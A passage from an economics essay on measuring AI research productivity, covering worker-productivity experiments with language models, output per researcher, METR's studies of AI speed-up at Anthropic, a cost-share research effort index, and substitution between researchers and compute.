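The economist Ali Merali attempted such a measurement in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. He recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through an online platform, after rejecting about 90 per cent of applicants. Each participant worked on a task from their own profession, such as correcting a report on a planned factory in Greece or analysing the results of a statistical test. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned each person one of 13 language models or none, so better workers could not choose better models. Experienced professionals graded the work from 0 to 7, and a grade of 5 or more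 raised the participant's pay from $15 to $30.

Participants finished about 8 per cent faster for each year newer their model was. To isolate the effect of compute, Merali compared models of different sizes and found that ten times as much training compute reduced the time by about 6 per cent. Training compute grew roughly sixfold a year over the period, so it accounts for about 56 per cent of the yearly improvement, which leaves about 44 per cent for algorithms.

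That remainder includes better training data, software optimisation and new model designs, as well as any extra compute that newer models used while answering. Merali also lists user learning, but random assignment should have made the users of old and new models about equally experienced, at least if he tested the models over the same period.

The remainder may also include part of the benefit of having any AI at all. Merali included the participants without AI when he estimated the yearly improvement, treating them as if they had a model from November 2022, but left them out when he estimated the effect of compute. The remainder is therefore the difference between estimates from two different groups.

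The split between compute and the remainder is very imprecise. The standard error of the compute effect is almost as large as the effect itself, so the data are compatible with compute explaining none of the improvement or all of it. The remainder reduced the time by as much as multiplying training compute by about 3.8 each year would have, which is close to several of the estimates from benchmarks. But if the true effect of compute were half as large, which is well within the margin of error, the factor would be 87. The agreement with the benchmark estimates is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

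Even the measured benefit of using AI in this experiment depends on the choice of output. Before adjusting for differences between tasks, participants with AI took 6 per cent less time on average than those without, which was not a statistically significant difference. Yet the average base earnings per minute of those with AI were 50 per cent higher. Pay per task was fixed, so a few people who finished very quickly could raise average earnings per minute a lot without changing the average time much.

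The results for quality differ even more. Merali also had graders assess answers that 11 of the models produced on their own for the analytical tasks, which did not require other software. The models' grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. Participants averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whether their model was small or large, so people improved on the weaker models' answers and made the strongest models' answers worse. More training compute therefore clearly improved output measured by the quality of the model's own work, but not output measured by the quality of the participants' finished work.

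## Progress per researcher

Output per researcher is the other common single-factor measure of AI progress. It applies to the research stage, where people and compute produce better algorithms, and it counts only the people as input. Economists have used the same measure to study whether research on computer chips, crops and medicines is becoming less productive.

### Research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat long-run growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. Rearranging gives the definition:

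research productivity = growth rate of the technology ÷ effective number of researchers

If 100 researchers improve a technology by 10 per cent a year, and the same 10 per cent later takes 200 researchers, research productivity has halved. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over about 45 years, research productivity in semiconductors therefore fell by roughly 6 per cent a year, or by half every 11 years.

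Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of "effective" researchers by dividing research spending by researchers' wages, so a budget of $50 million at a wage of $100,000 counts as 500 researchers, even if some of the money paid for equipment. For an AI company, this method would count a large compute bill as thousands of additional researchers. A measure of output per person has to start from headcount instead.

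Charles Jones's production function for research, often called the Jones law of motion, allows for two reasons why research productivity might fall. Improvements may get harder to find as the technology advances (a β above zero), and people working at the same time may duplicate each other's work (a λ below one). Dividing the growth rate of the technology by the research input I, here the number of researchers, gives research productivity:

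research productivity = θ × A^(−β) × I^(λ − 1)

If β is 1, doubling the level of the technology, A, halves research productivity. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory with four times the staff progresses only twice as fast, so output per researcher halves even though ideas are no harder to find. Research productivity is guaranteed to stay constant only if β is 0 and λ is 1, as in Paul Romer's 1990 growth model.

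Erdil and colleagues cite two pooled analyses of earlier estimates. One found weakly diminishing returns to a growing stock of ideas, and the other found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding more research input at once. Some of the decline in research productivity may therefore come from crowding rather than a shortage of good ideas. The equation is also hard to test. Erdil and colleagues warn that, in practice, often no measure of research input fits the data significantly better than a λ of zero, which would mean that research input makes no difference.

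### Counting researchers

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that outsiders can gather headcounts and hiring trends from public sources such as LinkedIn. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates that both put headcount growth at around 2 to 3 times a year. Epoch AI's estimate covers all staff at the leading laboratories from 2023 to 2025, and Whitfill and Wu's covers Anthropic and OpenAI from 2022 to 2024.

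These are counts of employees, not researchers. Chan and colleagues would leave out business, marketing, legal and operations staff, as well as people who build products on top of existing AI systems. The difference can be large at a company that has just started selling to the public. Suppose a laboratory grows from 1,000 employees to 2,500 while its researchers increase from 600 to 900. If its algorithms keep improving at the same percentage rate, research productivity falls by 60 per cent per employee but by only a third per researcher.

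If headcount at AI laboratories grows by a factor of 2 to 3 each year while algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate, their research productivity would fall by a half to two thirds every year. Research productivity in semiconductors took about a decade to halve. But most of this difference could come from the choice of whom to count. Erdil and colleagues note that in a new field, a narrow measure of research input often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. In their example of computer chess, an analyst could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. The laboratories' staff also grew from a small base, while their algorithms drew on ideas from universities and other companies.

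### Proportional or absolute improvement

Even with a perfect count of researchers, the trend in progress per researcher depends on the unit of output. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency and the number of researchers both triple every year, and that training a model with the initial methods would take 900 units of compute.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 300 | 900 |
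| Algorithmic efficiency, start to end of year | 1 to 3 | 3 to 9 | 9 to 27 |
| Compute needed for the model, start to end of year | 900 to 300 | 300 to 100 | 100 to 33 |
| Proportional gain in efficiency per 100 researchers | 200% | 67% | 22% |
| Absolute gain in efficiency per 100 researchers | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Compute saved on the model per 100 researchers | 600 | 67 | 7 |

Proportional improvement per researcher falls to a third of its previous value each year, as it would under Bloom and colleagues' definition. Absolute improvement per researcher stays constant. The compute each researcher saves on the original model falls to a ninth each year, because there are three times as many researchers and a third as much compute left to save.

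The Jones law with β and λ both equal to 1 fits this example. The growth rate of A is then θ × I ÷ A, so the absolute gain is θ × I, and every researcher adds the same amount however advanced the technology is. Whether ideas are getting harder to find in this case depends on how "harder to find" is defined. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the work of Bloom and colleagues, makes a similar objection. It accepts that ideas are getting harder to find under their specification, but questions why that specification should be the benchmark.

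The choice should follow from the question:

- To find out how many researchers it takes to keep efficiency tripling every year, use the proportional gain. It also suits questions about capability, since each tripling of effective compute adds roughly the same number of points to the ECI.
- The absolute gain suits a company that values effective compute for its own sake. With a fixed stock of chips, raising A by 2 is like adding two more such stocks running the original methods, whether A starts at 1 or at 9.
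- The compute saved on a fixed model matters to someone who wants to train that model and has no use for a better one.

When it is unclear whether the technology A in the Jones law should be a series X, its logarithm or e^X, Erdil and colleagues suggest using the form in which exponentially growing research input eventually leads to exponential growth in A. Under this rule, A should be e^ECI rather than the ECI, because the ECI has risen by a roughly steady number of points a year while headcount has multiplied.

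### What the laboratories report

AI companies also publish figures on their own staff's productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues cite two from Anthropic. Between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the lines of code each engineer merged into the company's shared code per day rose roughly eightfold. Anthropic's staff also estimated that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high.

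Both figures measure labour productivity, but the output in the first is code, which is an intermediate product. Engineers write code to run experiments, and only some experiments lead to better algorithms. An engineer with an AI assistant may also write longer programs for the same purpose, or programs that nobody would have bothered to write before.

Suppose AI lets engineers write eight times as much code and run twice as many experiments, but the share of experiments that lead to a better algorithm falls by half. Code per engineer rises eightfold, while the number of better algorithms found per engineer stays the same.

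METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In informal polls, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Yet benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, which give some evidence of final output, had risen only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

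Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI use.

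These figures allow a rough estimate of how much AI sped up the search for better algorithms. The estimate sets the old yearly gain in capability to 1 and assumes that compute and algorithms each contributed half, close to the split Ho and colleagues found in 2025.

1. If the pace has doubled, the yearly gain is now 2.
2. Compute still contributes 0.5, so algorithms contribute 1.5.
3. AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, or 0.8.
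4. Without AI, algorithms would have contributed 0.7.

AI therefore made algorithmic progress about 2.1 times as fast (1.5 ÷ 0.7), far less than 12 times. This figure is only illustrative, since each of its inputs is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

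### Speed and value

Such self-reports are high partly because people tend to think about speed rather than value. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster AI made their work and how much more valuable it made what they produced. The median answer was 3 times for speed and, across three differently worded questions, between 1.4 and 2 times for value.

Gains in speed and value can differ when AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on important analysis. With AI, the same analysis takes 30 hours, and she spends the other 10 building interactive charts that would have taken 90 hours by hand. All this work would have taken 130 hours without AI, so she works 3.25 times as fast. But if the charts are worth only as much as 10 hours of her old work, she produces 1.25 times as much value.

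Value is the better measure of research productivity, but the answers on value are uncertain too. Two of the three questions should have given nearly equivalent answers but did not. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI. METR closely examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of an earlier experiment in which people misjudged their own productivity.

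### Measuring the gain directly

In that experiment, run in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The programmers believed AI had saved them time, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

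The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. It still shows how unreliable self-reports can be. But nobody knows whether people still misjudge the effect by as much, so subtracting 40 points from a current survey answer would not be a sound correction.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated in a February update that AI reduced the time per task by 18 per cent for programmers who had also taken part in the first trial and by 4 per cent for new recruits. These reductions are equivalent to completing 1.22 and 1.04 times as many tasks per hour. Both confidence intervals include zero change.

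METR considers even these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline to take part. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once or switched to other work while an agent was busy, so it was unclear how long a task had taken.

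METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which all participants had the same task, making a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and were each randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the task was fixed, participants couldn't inflate the result by choosing work that suits AI. But the study compared the models only with each other, so it doesn't show how much either improves on working without AI, and a single optimisation task with an easily measured result may not represent research as a whole.

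### When compute replaces people

The pilot counted hours of active human work but not the compute that the two models used. All measures of output per person leave out such inputs. If a laboratory shifts work from people to AI systems, its output per person rises even if the AI costs as much as the people did.

Suppose that a laboratory employs 100 researchers, who each cost one unit of money and together produce 100 units of research. The laboratory then replaces half of them with AI systems that do the same work, and all prices stay the same.

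| | Before | AI costs as much as the people it replaces | AI costs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Cost of researchers | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Cost of running AI | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| Research output | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Output per researcher | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Output per unit of total cost | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |

Output per researcher doubles in both cases, but total efficiency improves in neither and falls by 23 per cent in the last column. A company that can't hire enough researchers might still accept the higher cost.

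The compute that laboratories use in this way appears to be growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running AI systems that write code for its staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share may have been tiny. A measure of output per person would count any resulting gain as higher staff productivity, because it leaves out the additional compute.

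Headcount does not have to fall as AI takes over more of the work. According to Infobae, METR heard at Anthropic that research still advanced mainly through people working with AI, not through fully autonomous contributions. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because people will still be needed for tasks such as setting research direction. Laboratories might then keep hiring, which would hold down output per researcher while AI did a growing share of the work. Once AI could also do the remaining tasks, a laboratory could cut its research staff from 100 to 1 without slowing progress, and output per researcher would rise 100-fold.

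## Combining researchers and compute in one input index

When researchers and compute are counted together, replacing staff with equally expensive AI systems no longer looks like a productivity gain. Economists' method for measuring multifactor productivity applies to AI research with few changes, and Cunningham and colleagues use it to define a research effort index, R, which combines human researchers, experimental compute and research inference compute. The main obstacle is that laboratories publish very few of the figures needed to calculate the index.

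### From cost shares to an index

To combine researchers and computing power in one index, an analyst needs the elasticity of research effort with respect to each input. Nobody has measured these elasticities directly, but an analyst can infer them from a laboratory's budget under two assumptions. The first is that the laboratory minimises costs, so the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of research effort. Otherwise, the laboratory could save money by moving dollars from one input to another. The second is constant returns to scale, which means that one per cent more of every input gives one per cent more research effort.

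A hypothetical laboratory spends $100 million a year on research: $35 million on researchers, $55 million on experimental compute and $10 million on research inference compute.

1. One per cent more of every input costs $1 million and raises research effort by 1 per cent.
2. An extra dollar adds the same amount whichever input it buys, so $350,000 raises research effort by 0.35 per cent.
3. One per cent more researchers costs exactly $350,000.

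The elasticity of research effort with respect to researchers is therefore 0.35, which is also their cost share. In symbols, let p be the price of an input, X its quantity, and μ the cost of one more unit of research effort. Cost minimisation requires, for every input,

p = μ × ∂R/∂X

Multiplying both sides by X gives the spending on that input. With constant returns, the terms X × ∂R/∂X add up to R (a result known as Euler's theorem), so total spending is μ × R. Dividing one by the other gives

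cost share = (∂R/∂X) × (X ÷ R) = elasticity

The growth of research effort is then the average growth of the inputs, weighted by their cost shares. With L for researchers, E for experimental compute, K for research inference compute and S for the cost shares:

growth of R = S_L × growth of L + S_E × growth of E + S_K × growth of K

As with the residual, growth this fast has to enter as logarithms:

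| Input | Cost share | Yearly growth | Logarithm | Share × logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 35% | 2.5 times | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Experimental compute | 55% | 3.3 times | 1.19 | 0.66 |
| Research inference compute | 10% | 10 times | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| Research effort index | 100% | 3.35 times | | 1.21 |

The shares and the tenfold growth are invented. The researcher figure is within the published range for headcount, and 3.3 is the growth in the world's stock of AI chips, which Cunningham and colleagues use as a guide to experimental compute.

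Dividing research output by R gives multifactor productivity. If this laboratory's research output tripled over the year, output per researcher would rise by 20 per cent, but multifactor productivity would fall by about 10 per cent.

The growth of R is most sensitive to research inference compute, the input about which least is known. If inference had no weight and the other two inputs kept their proportions, R would grow 2.96 times, compared with 3.8 times if inference had a weight of 20 per cent. In their own calculation, Cunningham and colleagues leave out inference, whose cost share they think is still low, and assume that researchers and experimental compute both triple each year, so R also triples whatever their weights.

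### Deflating the research budget

Total spending offers another route to the same index. Spending grows because a laboratory buys more inputs or because inputs cost more, so

growth of R = growth of total spending − growth of input prices

where the growth of input prices is again an average weighted by cost shares. Suppose that in the same laboratory pay rises by 10 per cent and the price of compute falls by 30 per cent. Total spending rises from $100 million to $293 million, and the price index falls to 0.82. Dividing 2.93 by 0.82 gives growth in research effort of about 3.6 times.

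This is higher than 3.35 because the cost shares changed during the year. Research inference compute rose from 10 to 24 per cent of the budget. If the analyst averages the starting and final shares, both routes give about 3.6.

The main difficulty is finding a suitable price index. Cunningham and colleagues point out that none of the many indices in national statistics fits a budget in which compute prices fall quickly and wages don't. Deflating the laboratory's spending by wages alone would give growth of 2.7 times, and deflating it by compute prices alone would give 4.2 times. An index for AI research has to combine wages and compute prices in proportions that match laboratories' actual use of researchers and compute, and only the laboratories know those proportions. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask them to publish their total research spending and their own price index.

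### How well the assumptions hold

A laboratory can minimise costs by balancing its inputs only if it can buy as much of each as it wants at the going price. A high chip price doesn't prevent this, because the laboratory can weigh the price against what the chips add. But if chips are rationed, the last dollar spent on compute may add more than the last dollar spent on researchers, in which case compute's cost share understates its elasticity.

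If the last dollar spent on compute were worth twice as much as the last dollar spent on researchers, the correct weight on compute in the example would be 79 per cent instead of 65, and R would grow 3.56 times instead of 3.35. The error is small because researchers and experimental compute grow at similar rates. It would be much larger if one stayed constant while the other grew tenfold.

Cunningham and colleagues argue that even when firms fail to minimise costs, their cost shares reflect what they believe each input adds. This argument applies when managers misjudge the value of compute, but not when they judge it correctly and can't get enough.

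The assumption of constant returns is mostly a convention. Research effort has no natural unit, so Cunningham and colleagues can define it to double whenever every input doubles. If duplicated work means that doubling every input raises the pace of discovery by only 41 per cent, the elasticities of discovery with respect to the three inputs might be 0.175, 0.275 and 0.05, which add up to 0.5. The cost shares would still be 35, 55 and 10 per cent, and the diminishing returns would be counted in the later step from research effort to better algorithms.

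The convention causes trouble only if the best mix of inputs changes with the size of the laboratory or its models. It may well change, since testing ideas for larger models may require larger experiments.

**Constant quality.** A headcount treats a new graduate and a leading scientist as equal. If a laboratory with 100 senior researchers earning $600,000 each hires 100 juniors at $300,000 each, its headcount doubles, but its labour input rises by only half, assuming pay reflects what people contribute. Outsiders can't make this correction because laboratories don't publish their staff numbers by seniority.

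The quality of AI systems changes much faster. Cunningham and colleagues measure effective AI labour as inference compute multiplied by a power of the model's capability. They estimate that one ECI point is equivalent to 16 to 35 per cent more inference compute, so a year's gain of 15 points is equivalent to 9 to 90 times as much. With a weight of only 10 per cent, this would raise the growth of R from 3.35 times to between 4.2 and 5.2 times, a correction too large to ignore even at the low end.

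An analyst can make the correction or leave it out, provided they interpret the results accordingly. Better AI systems appear as higher research productivity if the input is raw compute, and as more research effort if it is effective AI labour.

**The index omits free knowledge.** It counts only what a laboratory pays for, although much of the knowledge a laboratory uses comes free from universities and competitors. METR (2026) suggests how much this can matter. It studies the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

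Most early records adapted known techniques, and each 1 per cent reduction in time cost about $200 of contestants' labour. Later records were mostly original and cost about $2,500 per 1 per cent. Across the contest, an original change took roughly eight times as much effort per 1 per cent as a copied one. These figures are rough because METR had an AI model estimate most of the hours from the code and related discussions. For one change, the model's estimate was about 7 hours and the contestant's was 40.

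A laboratory that mostly copies published methods will therefore look far more productive than one that invents its own. If competitors stopped publishing, the copying laboratory's measured productivity would fall even though its staff worked as well as before.

### When the weights change

Cost shares in an AI laboratory can change greatly within months, whereas those in national accounts usually move slowly. In the most extreme case so far, OpenAI said that internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months as a share of research compute. OpenAI didn't give the starting share, but it can't have been above 1 per cent.

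Suppose that it was 0.1 per cent, that it rose to 10 per cent, and that total research compute didn't change. The share of all other research compute then fell from 99.9 to 90 per cent. An index of research compute that weights the two uses by their shares gives three very different answers:

| Weights | Contribution of coding inference | Whole compute index |
|---|---|---|
| Starting shares | +0.5% | −9.5% |
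| Average of starting and final shares | +26% | +14% |
| Final shares | +58% | +44% |

Yet the laboratory has exactly as much compute as before. If both uses run on the same chips at the same cost, the measured change in the quantity of compute should be zero.

Averaging the weights is a standard compromise, and O'Donnell calls the result the binary Törnqvist index. It works well for moderate changes but not for a 100-fold change in one step. If the share instead grows by the same factor each month and the analyst averages the weights month by month, the six steps together give a rise of only 0.5 per cent, so most of the error comes from having two observations instead of seven.

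O'Donnell objects that linking many short steps can make the result depend on the path between the first and last observation, so a laboratory that returned to its original inputs might not return to its original index value. He requires comparisons to be consistent across all periods, which fixed weights can guarantee. But when a share rises 100-fold, no fixed set of shares describes both the beginning and the end of the period.

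A simpler method is to add the two kinds of compute in FLOP, valued at the same price, and use cost shares only to combine total compute with researchers. A plain sum meets O'Donnell's requirements and gives zero in the OpenAI example. In the earlier illustration, total compute grows 4.3 times and R grows 3.6 times.

If chips cost the same in either use and research methods stay the same, a laboratory that minimises costs has no reason to move compute to coding inference. A 100-fold shift is therefore a sign that AI systems became much more useful for research. The plain sum counts that improvement as research productivity, while an index of effective AI labour would count it as input.

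### Can researchers replace compute?

With frequent data, the index can track past research effort whether or not people and compute are good substitutes, because the cost shares adjust. But the current shares alone are not enough to predict what would happen if AI systems multiplied the supply of research labour while compute stayed fixed.

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a cost-minimising laboratory to use about 2 per cent more compute per researcher. Inputs with a σ above 1 are substitutes, and those with a σ below 1 are complements. The usual formula, with equal starting shares and both inputs set to 1 at the start, is

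R = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

If labour grows 100-fold and compute doesn't grow at all, the results range from an enormous gain to none:

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ by comparing research compute per employee with wages relative to the rental price of chips at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 company-year observations, and two versions of the analysis gave opposite answers.

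The compute version measures compute in FLOP. As the price of compute fell steeply relative to wages, compute per employee rose more than proportionally. The estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) was 2.58, which makes people and compute strong substitutes.

The experiments version assumes that a laboratory has to test its methods at close to the size of its largest models. Its input is the number of such experiments, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. One experiment costs the price of compute multiplied by the size of a leading training run, and this cost rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they couldn't replace experiments with people. The estimated σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable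 from zero, and a σ of zero would make people and experiments perfect complements.

The experiments version has a serious data problem because companies don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, following a news report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of experiments constant by construction. They warn in a footnote that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

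The problem also affects the fitted equation, where training compute appears on both sides because research compute is set at a third of it. The estimate of σ therefore depends only on how headcount varied with prices for a given amount of training compute, and contains no independent information about research compute. The equation explains 98 per cent of the variation, but much of that fit follows automatically from having training compute on both sides.

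If the true ratio were different but constant, neither estimate would change. A ratio that changed over time would matter a great deal. The ratio's level is also in doubt, because the earlier estimate of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024 implies nine to one instead of one to three. Some of this gap may come from different definitions.

The result from the compute version isn't robust either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the conclusion from substitutes to complements, although they describe all their robustness tests as qualitatively similar. When they limited the data to 2020 and later, σ was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is consistent with either substitutes or complements.

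Later work has not settled the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements, but leaves the role of experimental compute to future research.

Whether compute is counted in FLOP or in experiments also affects the research effort index. Experimental compute grows 3.3 times a year in the illustration, while training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year. The number of experiments that laboratories could run at the size of leading models would therefore fall by 17 to 34 per cent a year. With the same cost shares, R would grow 1.4 to 1.6 times a year instead of 3.35. Laboratories can soften this effect by learning from smaller experiments, but the index would grow faster only if they kept getting better at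 doing so.

The best evidence would come from a laboratory that gave its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment but expect it to be expensive. Their cheapest alternative is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

If a manager estimated that progress would be 1.3 times as fast with twice the researchers, 1.4 times with twice the compute and 1.9 times with twice both, the elasticities of progress would be 0.38 for researchers and 0.49 for compute (the logarithm of each of the first two estimates divided by the logarithm of 2). That gives weights of 44 and 56 per cent. The separate gains multiply to 1.82, so the estimate of 1.9 would suggest that increasing both together helps somewhat more than their separate effects imply. But managers probably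 can't judge such small differences, and guesses about productivity have been unreliable before.

### Estimating the weights from other data

An analyst who doesn't trust cost shares could try to estimate the elasticities from historical data on inputs and output. But there are few years of data on AI, and researchers and compute have grown together for most of them, so their effects are hard to separate. Laboratories also spend more when research is going well, so the correlation between spending and progress overstates the effect of spending.

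*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* appears to offer such an estimate. It models AI output as

output = A × compute^0.2 × labour^0.8

and compares the predictions with about five decades of papers, patents and benchmark results. But the exponents don't come from fitting this equation to AI output. They come from American industry statistics, in which pay makes up about 80 per cent of value added in research and development services. The method is therefore another use of income shares, taken from a much broader industry.

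Value added is a poor guide to the importance of compute in an AI laboratory. It is output minus purchased goods and services, so it excludes compute rented from a cloud company. The remaining 20 per cent of value added also includes buildings, other equipment and profits. A 2024 estimate put salaries at only about a third of the cost of developing a frontier AI model. With a weight of 0.2 on compute and 0.8 on researchers, R in the illustration would grow 2.7 times instead of 3.35.

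The comparison with history is also a weak test. The paper measures compute by the stock of all computers owned by American businesses, and labour by the number of computer scientists and systems analysts. It finds that compute doubled about every two years while AI papers and patents doubled every ten. With an exponent of 0.2, compute alone would account for all the growth in papers and patents, leaving none for the growing workforce to explain. The model tends to predict too few papers and patents in the early decades and too many in the most recent one.

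On the benchmark measures, output doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than papers and patents. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* suggests that this is because a rising share of all computing went to AI. Nvidia's revenue, for example, grew from 3 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022. The explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the compute series leaves out much of the growth in the input that the model is supposed to measure.

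### Total cost per improvement

Another way to avoid weights is to express every input in dollars and measure the cost of an improvement. METR does this with the "expenditure horizon", the budget above which human researchers are more cost-effective than AI agents working alone. Agents tend to find easy improvements cheaply and then run out of ideas, while people keep making progress.

METR estimated the labour cost by interviewing two leading contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun and combining their answers with the AI model's estimates for other records. A 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This cost stayed surprisingly stable as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5 minutes, so METR could use a single price.

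For the AI side, METR started six models from a record set in March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 on its own computation and on experiments. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved nothing that survived retesting. The two best results were:

| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement after retesting | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Expenditure horizon at $2,500 per 1% | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon at $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
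| Horizon at $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |
| Part of the improvement the contest's maintainer would accept | about 60% | about 50% |

At METR's central price, people would have needed about $3,750 to match the improvement Opus 4.8 made with a budget of up to $10,000. The horizon is very sensitive to that price, which is based on a handful of interviews and a rough model. METR warns that the agents ran experiments wastefully and that people and agents working together might do better than either alone.

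METR's comparison counts the cost of both AI use and experiments for agents, but only labour for people. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the agents' total in most runs. Leaving out people's compute matters little in this contest, because the two contestants spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on compute for all their records, while their labour, at the reported average of 24 hours a record, would come to about $90,000. One of them said that the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". At a frontier laboratory, where one experiment can cost far more than a week of a researcher's labour, the same omission would greatly understate the cost of human research.

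The contest also shows why cost shares from research done by people may not apply to research done by AI. The contestants and the agents worked on the same problem, but compute made up less than a tenth of the contestants' costs and most of the agents' costs.

In a companion note, METR (2026) describes a related measure, the least money an agent needs to reach a fixed score. It resembles the fixed-performance measure of algorithmic efficiency, but uses dollars instead of FLOP, and has a similar weakness. If newer models improve mainly at high budgets, the saving at an easy target will understate their progress.

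Both measures help a manager decide where to spend the next dollar, but neither measures productivity in O'Donnell's sense, because both depend on prices. If chip prices halved, the cost of most of METR's agent runs would fall by 35 to 45 per cent without any improvement in the agents. The research effort index separates such price changes from changes in quantity, if the analyst has the data.

### Which figures are public

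The review of available evidence in Cunningham and colleagues, from September 2026, shows how little of the index outsiders can calculate:

| What the index needs | Public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in researchers | Estimates of total staff at leading laboratories | Research staff alone, by seniority |
| Researchers' cost share | One estimate from 2024, about a third of model development costs | Later years and individual laboratories |
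| Growth in experimental compute | Growth of the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3 times a year | Experimental compute at each laboratory over time |
| Cost share of experimental compute | Its share of research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, with similar ratios for some Chinese companies and one open model family | Its share of total research spending, including pay |
| Growth in research inference compute | OpenAI's statement about a 100-fold rise in the share for coding | Starting level, total quantity, other laboratories |
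| Cost share of research inference compute | None | Everything |
| Total research spending | Estimates of compute spending for several laboratories, from company filings | Pay, and a series over several years |
| Input prices | Chip rental prices and scattered information on salaries | A price index that combines them |
| Unpaid outside knowledge | None for whole laboratories | Any measure of its quantity or value |

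Spending on training data is also mostly secret. Cunningham and colleagues place data in the training stage, outside R, so even a complete index of research effort would leave out the experts laboratories pay to write questions and answers.

Laboratories could fill many of these gaps without revealing their methods. If they published their monthly spending on staff, experimental compute and research inference compute, and the average price of each, the index could be calculated by either route. Even the budget shares alone would help. With the growth rates in the illustration, knowing that research inference compute takes 5 per cent of the budget rather than 20 would narrow the estimated growth of R from a range of 3.0 to 3.8 times to about 3.1 times.

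## Quality-adjusted prices as an indirect measure

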